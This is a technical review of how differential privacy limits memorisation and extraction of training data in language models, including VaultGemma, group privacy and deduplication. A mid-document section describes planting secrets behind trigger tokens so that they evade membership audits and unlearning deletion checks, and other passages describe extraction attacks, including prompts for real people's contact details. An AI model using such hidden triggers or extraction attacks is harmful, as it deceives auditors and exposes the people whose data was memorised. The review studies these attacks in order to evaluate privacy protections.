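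### Is predictable text a leak?

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that DP is the wrong tool for limiting extraction. It limits how much a record can raise a passage's probability, but the harm may depend on the passage's total probability. They compared the probabilities of email fragments before and after GPT-2 was fine-tuned on them. Some fragments were highly probable afterwards even though their probability had risen little, while others were still very unlikely after a large rise. They propose measuring the attacker's effort instead, so that a protected passage is safe at level b if an attacker would need at least 2^b queries on average to obtain it.

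Che and colleagues reply that the bound already shows where DP stops helping. If a model satisfies DP and a secret still comes out more often than the risk limit, then k₀, the probability that a blind attacker guesses the secret, must have been above the threshold. At an epsilon of 2 and a risk limit of 1%, that threshold is 0.135%, so a blind attacker must have a better than 0.135% chance of guessing any "private but extractable" secret. They acknowledge that the two definitions of extraction are not equivalent, because theirs fixes the context of the secret and the other lets the passage appear after any prompt.

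Both arguments are sound, and the disagreement is mostly about what should count as harm. No method that works record by record can protect a person whose name the model would have produced even if the record had been left out of training, just as none can protect the smoker whose premiums rise. A publisher still has a complaint when the model reproduces its famous novel word for word, because copyright protects the text however predictable it has become.

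### Memorised but not extractable, and the reverse

DP also limits counterfactual memorisation, which is how much training on a passage changes the model's expected score on it. For any score between 0 and 1, such as the average probability that the model gives to the correct next token, Che and colleagues prove that the change is at most tanh(ε/2) when δ = 0. At ε = 2 this bound is 0.76, so training on a record could in principle make a large difference to its score, even though the same guarantee keeps a random ten-digit number practically safe.

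Without DP, neither measure limits the other, and Che and colleagues prove this with two artificial models.

A model can give a secret's tokens higher probability without making the secret easy to extract. Suppose the vocabulary has 16 tokens and the secret is four tokens long. At each position, the model divides its probability equally among the correct token and three others chosen at random. After a wrong token, it divides its probability equally among four random tokens. The correct token's average probability is 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for a model that never saw the secret, so a memorisation score shows a clear increase. But the secret is now one of 256 equally likely continuations, so the best single guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. For a 16-token secret, the chance would be about 1 in four billion.

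This depends on the correct token and the decoys being equally probable. If the correct token is even slightly more probable at every step, greedy decoding recovers the whole secret. When Che and colleagues trained a small network on data with this structure, it learned to balance the probabilities well enough that the true continuation ranked 26th of 256. It is unknown whether ordinary text ever produces such a pattern.

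The other model behaves exactly like one trained without the secret, except after a special trigger token that appears nowhere in the secret's own document. After the trigger, it outputs the secret every time, so one prompt is enough to extract it. Its loss on that document is the same as that of a model trained without the secret, so no score computed from that loss detects the memorisation.

A DP guarantee rules out the trigger model when the secret is unpredictable and occurs in only one record, because the extraction bound covers every possible prompt. An audit covers only what the auditor measures. The trigger model passes the many audits that check whether a model gives suspiciously low loss to a document. An audit that prompts the model with the start of the document and looks for the rest would also miss it. A loss-based audit of the decoy model, by contrast, reports a leak that an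 attacker can hardly exploit.

The trigger is easy to create. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of about 1.5 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with documents that pair a trigger with a secret. The trigger produced the secret at least 98% of the time, and the secret's own context essentially never did. Five standard membership tests were set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best test flagged only 8% to 23%. For secrets of 16 tokens, the best test flagged at least 94%, because the model had also learned how each token of the secret follows the one before.

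A stronger test, which trains additional models for comparison, identified the secrets at every length. But it did no better than chance when a lookup table returned the secret after the trigger and an unmodified public model answered everything else.

These cases require someone who controls how the model is trained or served, such as a dishonest fine-tuning company. Adding documents to someone else's training set is not enough to hide the leak, because if the model also trains on the document containing the secret, its loss on that document falls and the audit detects it.

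The same weakness affects checks on deletion. Che and colleagues planted one secret behind a trigger and another in plain text, then applied standard methods for removing information from a model until both secrets passed a verifier's deletion check. The plain-text secret had mostly disappeared, but the trigger still produced the other secret every time in three of four tests and 81% of the time in the fourth.

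Audits that try to extract a planted canary avoid the problem of misleading loss scores, but they need a canary that is hard to guess. In one experiment with an epsilon of 1 and a list of four guesses, an attacker recovered a predictable canary 41% of the time. That is within the guarantee, which allows up to 76%, and blind guessing would have succeeded about 36% of the time. An auditor who used this canary would have mistaken the 41% rate for a serious violation, even though the implementation was correct. Using the same procedure, the attacker recovered a random 10-bit canary only 1% of the time.

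## Is a rare record protected?

Differential privacy (DP) protects a passage best when it occurs in only one training record. A model trained without that record could learn nothing about the passage, and at a small epsilon, a model trained with the record behaves almost the same way.

"Rare" can also describe a fact that appears in only a few records, such as an obscure scientist's birthplace that six web pages mention. A guarantee for each record does not hide the birthplace, because the other five pages also state it. But clipping and noise reduce how much the model learns from all six pages, so it may never learn the fact. This helps a scientist who wants privacy but not a reader who wants to look up the birthplace.

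Google DeepMind similarly says that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. The company does not specify how many sequences that takes.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell which records occur only once. Google DeepMind assembled the training data by sampling documents from many sources, giving better sources more weight. The same document could enter up to seven times, though for most sources it entered fewer than three times. The guarantee treats the copies as separate records, so a page published once may have two or three records in the data.

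### Why accurate models memorise rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to expect that protecting rare records reduces accuracy. When a program learns to label photographs, each label covers many small groups of similar pictures, such as one species of bird seen from below. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Some groups will have exactly one picture in the training set.

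Remembering the label of such a picture is useless if its group is so rare that the program will never see another member. If the group makes up about one in n of all pictures, others will turn up later, and a program that remembered the label will get them right. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the program does best if it memorises the label of every picture that is the only example of its group, including the useless ones.

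Feldman applies the idea of counterfactual memorisation to labels and calculates how much less accurate a program is if it doesn't memorise them. The example has 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 training examples, about 17% of them are the only one from their group. A program that does not fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible program, which errs about 15% of the time when there are ten labels.

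DP rules out this kind of memorisation. For an example whose label the rest of the data cannot predict, Feldman proves that

chance of the right label ≤ e^ε · (chance of the likeliest label) + δ

This limit has the same form as the one on extraction, with the label in place of the secret. With ten equally likely labels, an epsilon of 1.8 and a negligible delta, the program gets the single example right at most about 60% of the time, whereas a program without DP can always get it right. The inequality that protects a telephone number also limits how well the model can learn a useful rare case, because training treats both the same way.

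The theorem is about labels, and a classifier can memorize that an unusual photograph shows a finch without being able to reproduce the photograph. This distinction is weaker for language models because their label is the next token, so learning to predict the tokens of a rare passage is a step towards reproducing it. Even so, the theorem does not show that a good language model must be able to reproduce any passage word for word.

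It is also uncertain how much real memorisation the argument explains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that the analysis assumes extreme data in which single examples play a central role. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), a follow-up that looked for the effect in neural networks, acknowledges that long-tailed data alone did not establish the effect. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare cases also help a model handle new combinations of them.

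### Noise too small for a guarantee

In practice, extraction often fails with far less noise than a meaningful guarantee requires. Carlini and colleagues found this in 2018 when they trained a small network of about 600,000 parameters on 5 megabytes of financial news containing one canary. They made 100 passes over the data with DP-SGD, using a delta of 10⁻⁹ and various amounts of noise.

| Epsilon | Loss on new text | Estimated exposure of the canary |
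|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No DP | 1.17 | 31.0 |

The canary could be extracted only from the model trained without DP. If training on a canary had no effect, its exposure would average about 1.4 and would exceed 3.2 about one time in nine, so the DP models' exposures are close to what chance would produce. An epsilon of a billion guarantees no practical limit on leakage, since e^ε is astronomically large, yet the model trained with that epsilon leaked hardly more than the one trained with an epsilon of 0.65.

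Poorer learning alone does not explain why the DP models memorised the canary less. Carlini and colleagues also trained a model without DP, using a simpler optimiser. Its loss was 1.86, worse than that of any DP model in the table, yet the canary's exposure was 9.5. The DP model with an epsilon of a billion memorised the canary much less, even though it had learned English much better.

Ganesh and colleagues saw something similar in modern language models. They trained models of several sizes on a public collection of educational web pages, using the architecture of Google's open Gemma 2 family. They then prompted each model with the start of training passages and checked whether greedy decoding produced the rest. A small noise multiplier hardly affected a model's quality but greatly reduced the share of passages it reproduced.

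Some passages could still be extracted at noise multipliers of 0.01 and above. The researchers read them and concluded that most were predictable text, such as "6789" after the prompt "12345". That conclusion would be better supported if they had also tested similar passages that were not in the training data.

A noise multiplier of 0.01 is about a sixtieth of VaultGemma's. An attacker who saw a noisy gradient and knew the rest of the batch could see a record's contribution at up to 100 times the noise's standard deviation. The formal guarantee has to cover this attacker, so it is practically meaningless. Someone typing prompts is a far weaker attacker, who needs the model to produce a long run of correct tokens to extract a passage, and a little noise and clipping may be enough to prevent that.

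These results are encouraging for developers who cannot use a small epsilon. But if an extraction test recovers nothing whether epsilon is 1 or a billion, passing it does not show that a model has the stronger guarantee.

Neither experiment separates the effect of clipping from that of noise. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compare clipping alone with clipping plus noise. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, each planted between 1 and 50 times. They trained each model normally, with clipping only, and with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, repeating each run three times. They counted an extraction as successful if the model, prompted with the words before a planted address or number, produced it anywhere in its output.

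Clipping alone helped some models but failed when secrets were repeated many times. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it cut extraction of secrets planted ten times from 64.4% to almost nothing, but the attack still recovered every secret planted 50 times. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised extraction of secrets planted 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%. When noise was added, the researchers extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts across all models, runs and numbers of copies. Drawing ten random samples per secret also recovered none, though Noor and colleagues accept that stronger attacks might succeed.

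### What VaultGemma's zero shows

The largest test of a model pretrained with DP was on VaultGemma, Google DeepMind's own model. Google DeepMind ran the 50-token discoverable extraction test on about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data, spread evenly across the sources. It counted a continuation as memorised if it matched the training text exactly or approximately, meaning within an edit distance of 10%. VaultGemma produced no match of either kind, while every Gemma model trained without DP produced some.

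The comparison disadvantages VaultGemma in one respect. Memorisation has fallen with each generation of Gemma as Google changed its training methods, but VaultGemma used the same older methods and mixture of data as Gemma 2.

With a million samples, the test would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one match if VaultGemma had reproduced three passages in every million. If it had reproduced passages as often as the Comma model did on passages with a single copy (0.9%), the test would have found about 9,000 matches.

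But a zero is weaker evidence of protection for passages that occur once, because models without DP seldom reproduce those either. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning almost never made a secret extractable if it was planted once. In a separate run with Gemma 2 2B, they planted the same 50 secrets different numbers of times and extracted none at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten. In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022), Downey, Dai and colleagues also saw no memorisation of test sentences that appeared eight times or fewer, so they planted theirs at least 32 times in their main experiments. The models in both studies were small, as VaultGemma is. Models without DP do sometimes reproduce single-copy passages, as Comma did.

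A random sample may consist mostly of such passages, as Barmina and colleagues' sample from Comma's corpus did. If Google's data is similar, most of the memorisation in the other Gemma models probably came from the small part of the sample with many copies. In OLMo 3's corpus, however, most of the sampled passages had copies. Google DeepMind does not break its million samples down by number of copies, so the test gives no separate rate for passages with one copy and passages with fifty. (A later attack on VaultGemma has more to say about repeated text.)

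Two further features of the test weaken the result. VaultGemma is a small model that performs about as well as GPT-2, and less capable models generally memorise less. The fairest comparison would be with an otherwise identical model trained without clipping or noise, which Google DeepMind did not include. The test also checks only the text that the model generates, not how probable the true continuation was. It would most likely miss a passage that the model produces once in 500 attempts, and Cooper and colleagues found that greedy tests fail to detect many extractable passages in OLMo 2.

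Testing a random sample of training sequences is still useful because the guarantee covers every sequence, so the sample checks it directly. If a passage occurs once and is practically impossible to guess from the rest of the data, the extraction bound means that VaultGemma's training has at most a chance of roughly delta, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, of producing a model that completes it. Across a million such passages, the chance of even one match would be at most about 1 in 9,000. A correct training program should therefore produce no matches, and finding several would have shown a fault such as missing noise or a clipping step that did nothing. The test also needs no planted secrets, which a developer would have to add before an expensive training run.

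VaultGemma's training data includes code, yet none of the samples led to a match, which is a stronger result than the guarantee requires. DP permits a model to memorize a software licence copied into thousands of code files, because the licence is in thousands of sequences. Perhaps the samples contained little text of that kind, or perhaps VaultGemma is poor at long exact recall.

### What happens to facts that few records contain

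An attacker looks for the change that a single record makes to the weights, and the model learns from that same change. Under the linear-loss estimate for VaultGemma, one sequence shifts the weights by about 2% of the noise's standard deviation, so about 48 sequences would have to shift them in exactly the same direction to match one standard deviation. Sequences that share a fact usually differ in everything else, so the number needed is probably higher.

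In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. They invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes with different amounts of noise. Each fact appeared 1 to 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned when the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one half.

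Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the training data. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only facts that appeared at least 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 appearances per pass even at an epsilon of 1,311, and it learned none of the facts at the lower epsilons tested.

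These thresholds do not apply to a model like VaultGemma. The 30 invented facts and their copies total only 580 examples per pass, and the batches held about 64. DP noise does the most damage in datasets this small, and VaultGemma's batches were about 8,000 times larger. The experiment still shows that noise can stop a model from learning a fact at all, and that the number of repetitions needed to learn it rises steeply as epsilon falls.

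Ramesh and colleagues also ran a test with real facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on artificial intelligence, mostly about newer products, and 231 newer articles on science. They asked the model to write each article from its title. A second language model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real one.

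| Training of GPT-J | AI articles: claims supported | Science articles: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4 to 5 points. With DP, the gain was less than half as large on science articles. On AI articles, it was about a fifth as large at an epsilon of 16, and there was no gain at 8. These differences are small, and on AI articles the difference between no DP and an epsilon of 16 is not statistically significant. Human raters found a larger gap. In the better half of the AI articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims when the model was trained without DP and 32% when it was trained at an epsilon of 16. The automatic checker's judgments often differed from the raters', so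 its ranking of the models is more reliable than its exact percentages.

The comparison with VaultGemma tests pretraining. On the AI articles, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims had support, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2 XL, whose training data dates from 2019. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 scored 50.4%, and GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%. Ramesh and colleagues think VaultGemma's training data probably included the science articles, which GPT-2 XL cannot have seen, yet the two models scored almost the same. One likely reason is that thousands of web pages discuss well-known AI products and few discuss a narrow scientific topic. But the study did not count how often the topics appeared in the training data, and VaultGemma is weaker than Gemma 3 in general.

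VaultGemma's benchmark scores also suggest that differentially private training hurts factual recall more than general skills. On TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts, VaultGemma scored 11.2 and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8, so VaultGemma reached less than a third of Gemma's score. On SIQA, a multiple-choice test of social common sense, the scores were 46.2 and 49.3. Guessing gets about a third of SIQA right, but even after subtracting that, VaultGemma reached most of Gemma's score.

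A model that has not learned a fact about someone may make one up. Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-J fine-tuned with DP spread its probability over more possible next tokens, and they suspect that some of it moved to wrong answers. If so, an attacker who asks about an obscure person is more likely to get an invented detail, which helps privacy but can still harm that person.

### Groups with few records

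If noise hides what only a few records share, the model should lose the most accuracy on the people and topics with the fewest records. Feldman calculates an example with ten possible labels and two groups, each containing 5,000 kinds of case. The larger group has 50,000 training examples and the smaller has 10,000. With an epsilon of about 1.8, the limit on memorisation adds 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

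In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model with DP-SGD to classify faces by gender. It was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the same kind of model trained without DP. They found similar gaps in other tasks, including judging the sentiment of text. They attribute the gaps to clipping, which shortens the unusually long gradients of unfamiliar examples, and to the added noise, which then obscures what remains. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach the same explanation using a theoretical model of neural network training, in which DP-SGD's error on rare kinds of example is much higher than its overall error.

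The accuracy loss varies widely. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for the under-represented one. On two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the outcome also depends on the type of model and the complexity of each group's data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, so the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain.

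Rare groups may also get less privacy in practice. An overall epsilon limits the privacy loss of the least protected record, and most records are better protected than it implies. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates an epsilon for each training image and finds that groups with lower accuracy generally have higher values. In one standard image dataset, the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats, the class the model recognised worst, than for cars, the class it recognised best. In a dataset of faces, the average was 35% higher for the ethnic group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Membership inference attacks were also generally more successful against groups with higher epsilons.

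Feldman suggests that a developer could even out accuracy across groups by using a weaker privacy setting for the smaller ones, if the gain justifies the extra risk. Based on evidence from images, those groups already have the least protection.

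## What happens when a record is repeated?

Record-level differential privacy (DP) limits how much one record can affect a model. Several records that contain the same text can together have a larger effect, but the definition of DP limits that effect too.

### Group privacy

Suppose that k training sequences contain the same telephone number. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of datasets, each differing from the next in one record. Call the first dataset D and the last one, which no longer contains the number, D*. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Substituting each of these inequalities into the one before it gives

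Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) · Pr(M(D*) ∈ S) + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This rule is called group privacy. Epsilon grows by at most a factor of k, and delta is multiplied by the factor in brackets, which equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes a simpler and looser version, where the new delta is k · e^(kε) · δ.

VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of 2 for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. One document could enter its training data up to seven times, and Google DeepMind counts each repeated sequence as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, epsilon becomes 14 and delta rises from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the highest chance that a single guess succeeds, calculated by using the epsilon and delta for repeated copies in the one-copy bound on extraction.

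| Sequences containing the secret | Epsilon for the group | A secret nobody could guess | A random ten-digit number | A random four-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.074% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.55% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | no limit |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | no limit |
| 10 | 20 | 0.8% | 5.7% | no limit |
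| 13 | 26 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Each extra copy multiplies the bound by about 7.4, which cancels most of the protection from one more random digit. Three random digits are enough to keep the chance of extraction below 1% when the secret appears once, but nine are needed when it appears seven times. From 13 copies on, the delta term alone exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, however long the secret is.

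Most documents are in the upper rows, because Google DeepMind sampled documents from most of its sources fewer than three times. But the relevant count is the number of sequences that contain the secret, and repeated sampling is only one way to raise it. The training program cuts long documents into several sequences, so a telephone number at the top and bottom of a long page may be in two of them. If three websites carry the same page and the program draws each version seven times, the telephone number is in at least 21 sequences.

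### Tighter limits for several copies

The group rule overestimates the privacy loss of DP-SGD because it uses only a single pair of epsilon and delta, without the details of training. Ganesh instead computes a guarantee for k copies that is exact for an attacker who sees every intermediate model. If each record enters a batch with probability q, the number of copies in a batch follows Binomial(k, q). At each step, the attacker must distinguish noise alone from noise plus that number, and a privacy accountant adds up the loss over all the steps.

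The older approach can also fail numerically, because it needs a one-record guarantee with an extremely small delta. For a run of 2,000 steps with 1% of the records in each batch, a widely used program returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more records.

For VaultGemma, a rough calculation by Ganesh's method gives an epsilon of about 7 for seven copies, at the original delta. This would limit the chance of extracting a four-digit code to roughly one in ten, whereas the group rule gives no limit. The improvement is large because each sequence enters only about four of the 100,000 batches, so the chance that any two of the seven copies share a batch is about 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the dataset has 12.7 billion sequences, since Google DeepMind has not published the sampling rate. When batches contain a larger share of the data, the improvement disappears. In Ganesh's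 example with 1% of the records in each batch, the exact epsilon for k copies is at least k times the one-record value at the same delta.

Che and colleagues derived an exact limit of another kind, on counterfactual memorisation. For two copies at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, the group rule allows the model's expected score on a passage to change by 0.762, from 0.119 with no copies to 0.881 with two. The score can't change that much, because the guarantee must also hold for each copy added. Starting from 0.119, the first copy can raise the score to at most 0.324, but a score of 0.881 with two copies requires at least 0.676 with one. The largest change that satisfies the guarantee at both steps is 0.632, with scores of 0.184 for no copies, 0.5 for one and 0.816 for two.

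For any even number of copies, the limit is 1 − e^(−kε/2), and a procedure that publishes a noisy count of the copies reaches it. The improvement matters mainly when epsilon is small. At VaultGemma's epsilon of 2, the limit is 0.86 for two copies and 0.98 for four, so it rules out very little.

Che and colleagues also tested repetition directly by fine-tuning a language model with 410 million parameters on text containing secrets planted one, two, four or eight times, at epsilons from 0.05 to 16. They extracted no secrets, and the memorisation score stayed within 0.006 of zero in all 28 settings. Without clipping and noise, the score was 0.007 for one copy, 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight.

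These results fit those of Noor and colleagues, who extracted nothing at an epsilon of 5, even from secrets planted 50 times. In practice, a record repeated a few dozen times can resist extraction even when the formal guarantee for the group of copies gives no meaningful protection. Some passages in a large language model's training data occur far more often than that.

### Repeated passages in VaultGemma

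Google DeepMind's own test of VaultGemma found no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that most of the passages in that test occur only once, so they tested passages that models are more likely to have memorised.

They started from a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile, where its first half is always followed by the same second half. They excluded passages whose second half repeats itself or already appears in the first half. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460. They gave each model the first half and compared its greedy continuation with the second half, counting exact matches and near matches that differ in up to a given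 share of the tokens.

| Continuation compared with the original | VaultGemma 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7.6% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Up to 5% different | 9.8% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Up to 10% different | 12.7% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 21.2% |
| Up to 20% different | 18.1% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 27.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages verbatim, roughly 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B. With five random samples per passage instead of one greedy continuation, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%, so the relative gap stayed about the same. The relative gap widened when the models had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50, with VaultGemma completing 4.3% of the passages and Gemma 2 completing 7.8%.

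These matches do not show that VaultGemma's guarantee is false, but five copies of each passage cannot explain them. If nobody could have guessed any of the 14,460 passages, and each had been in exactly five of VaultGemma's training sequences, the chance of even one match would have been about 0.5% under the group rule. Nearly all the matching passages must therefore have been partly predictable or have occurred in many more than five sequences.

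Both explanations are plausible. VaultGemma's training data is dozens of times larger than the Pile, so a passage with five copies in the Pile could have hundreds in Google's data. One of the passages that VaultGemma completed was the second half of a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string of characters. An unguessable string that appears in ten sequences has at most a 0.8% chance of extraction, so this one probably appeared in more than ten. Web pages include such strings when they load popular software libraries, and thousands of pages can contain the same one. On the linear-loss estimate, a thousand sequences pushing the weights in the same direction would shift them by about 20 standard deviations of the noise, far too much for the noise to mask.

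The 7.6% rate is hard to interpret. Google has not released VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check whether the passages were in it. If some were missing, the rate for the passages that VaultGemma did see would be higher. Diwan and colleagues also did not test the model on similar text that it could not have seen, so some matches may be standard wording that a good model would predict. The copy counts may also need checking, because Al Sahili and colleagues took passages from what appears to be the same benchmark and described each as occurring exactly once.

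The comparison between models does not isolate the effect of DP either. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's training recipe but has about twice as many parameters, while Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size but was trained differently. VaultGemma's weaker abilities may also account for part of the gap.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases, the answer matched public information about a real person. They say that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they could not check the training data. Only 60 of the prompts were different, because they filled six templates with ten names, and a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. They did not try the prompts on a model trained without DP. A model that has learned how organisations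 format their email addresses can also produce a real person's address by combining a common name with a well-known organisation.

Dreben argues in *Two numbers from VaultGemma* that the 0% and the 7.6% can both be right because the two tests measured different things, and that neither contradicts the formal guarantee. Google DeepMind tested how often the model reproduces typical training text, and Diwan and colleagues tested how often it reproduces text that is especially easy to memorise. Dreben proposes a practice taken from clinical trials, in which a developer would publish the tests it accepts as evidence about a model's privacy claims before releasing the model, so that nobody could choose a favourable test after seeing the results. A developer who had committed to a test of repeated text could not dismiss a bad result by saying that the test was the wrong one, though this would not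 settle what VaultGemma has memorised.

### Why personal details are in many records

Extracting licences and software hashes is mostly harmless. Group privacy matters more for personal information, which also tends to appear in many records. People put their telephone number at the bottom of every email, court documents name the same defendant on each page, and friends pass on the news of someone's illness. A group of people may know these details without the details being public.

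Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* by distinguishing who wrote a text from whom it is about. DP on its own hides whether a particular person contributed a record. If several people each write that a certain woman has cancer, DP can hide each writer's contribution while the model still learns her diagnosis.

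They measured the effect on versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on European court cases, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They generated about four million tokens from each model and used software to find names, addresses and other personal details in the output. To avoid counting details that GPT-2 could produce before fine-tuning, they removed any that appeared in a large sample from the original model. The figures below are for the largest model they tested with DP.

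| Fine-tuning data | Share of personal details extracted, no DP | Share extracted, epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |

Without DP, a detail that occurred twice as often in the training data was extracted about twice as often. With DP, a detail with the same number of occurrences was extracted about a tenth as often as without it. Larger models leaked more of the court data when trained without DP, but with DP, models of every size leaked about 3% of it.

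An attacker would also have had trouble telling which of the DP model's generated details came from its training data. For the court cases, only about 3% of the personal details it generated were in that data, compared with 30% for the model without DP. Some of that 3% is probably chance, since a model that writes many common names will get some right. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned small models from 2019 with a fairly large epsilon, so the percentages are weak evidence about models such as VaultGemma. The study is useful mainly because it shows DP reducing the leakage of repeated details by different amounts in different kinds of text.

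### Removing duplicates

The simplest remedy is to delete repeated text before training, which reduces k, the number that multiplies epsilon. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) concludes that developers who train with DP still need to deduplicate, because exact and near-exact copies can together have a large effect on the model.

Deduplication works best on text that people copy mechanically, such as licences and syndicated news. Most deduplication programs look for long stretches of identical tokens, so they miss two pages that give the same address in different words. Copies also return if a developer removes duplicates and then samples some documents several times to give good sources more weight.

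Deduplication can also weaken the guarantee it is meant to support. DP-SGD's analysis assumes that adding one record to the original data adds one record to the training set. If the developer deletes all copies of any repeated passage, however, adding a second copy removes the first, so one person's record can affect whether another person's is used in training. If adding one record can cause the deletion of d similar records, the developer has to treat them all as a group, with an epsilon of up to d + 1 times the stated one.

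*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that attackers can exploit deduplication. An attacker who can add to the training set inserts data that deduplication will delete only if a target record is present. The attacker then checks whether the model learned the added data, which reveals whether the target was in the training set. On image classifiers trained without DP, the attack correctly identified 98% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. An earlier attack that did not use deduplication found at most 6.3% at the same rate. A variant for text can reveal a missing word in a known document, such as the medical condition on a standard form.

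The paper still recommends deduplication, on the grounds that leaving copies in the data is far riskier. That seems right for web-scale training, where the copies already exist and an attacker has to plan ahead to plant anything. But a developer who quotes an epsilon should state whether it applies to the data before or after deduplication. If it applies only afterwards, it does not cover information that leaks through the choice of which records to delete.

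### Protecting a person instead of a record

Another remedy is user-level DP, which treats everything that one person contributed as a single record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes this as often the most straightforward and meaningful form of the guarantee.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluates two ways to protect all of a person's records together. One is to limit each person to k records, train with ordinary DP-SGD and calculate the guarantee for groups of k. If a person wrote 40 training sequences and the developer wants an epsilon of 2 for all of them together, the general group rule requires an epsilon of 0.05 for each sequence, which takes a lot of noise. Keeping only four sequences per person raises the epsilon for each sequence to 0.5, but the model learns from less text.

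The other way changes the training step. The program draws people at random instead of records, averages the gradients of some of each person's records, and clips the average. Each person then has the same maximum influence as a single record would, however much they wrote. Because a dataset has fewer people than records, the program has fewer contributions to average and the noise has more effect. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found methods of this kind generally work better than sampling individual records.

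Both methods assume that each record belongs to one person. That assumption fails for an email, which can contain private information about its sender and its recipients. If Alice writes to Bob about his surgery and the developer assigns the email only to Alice, the guarantee for Bob does not cover that email. Even if Bob mentioned the surgery in his own emails, protecting only those would not hide it.

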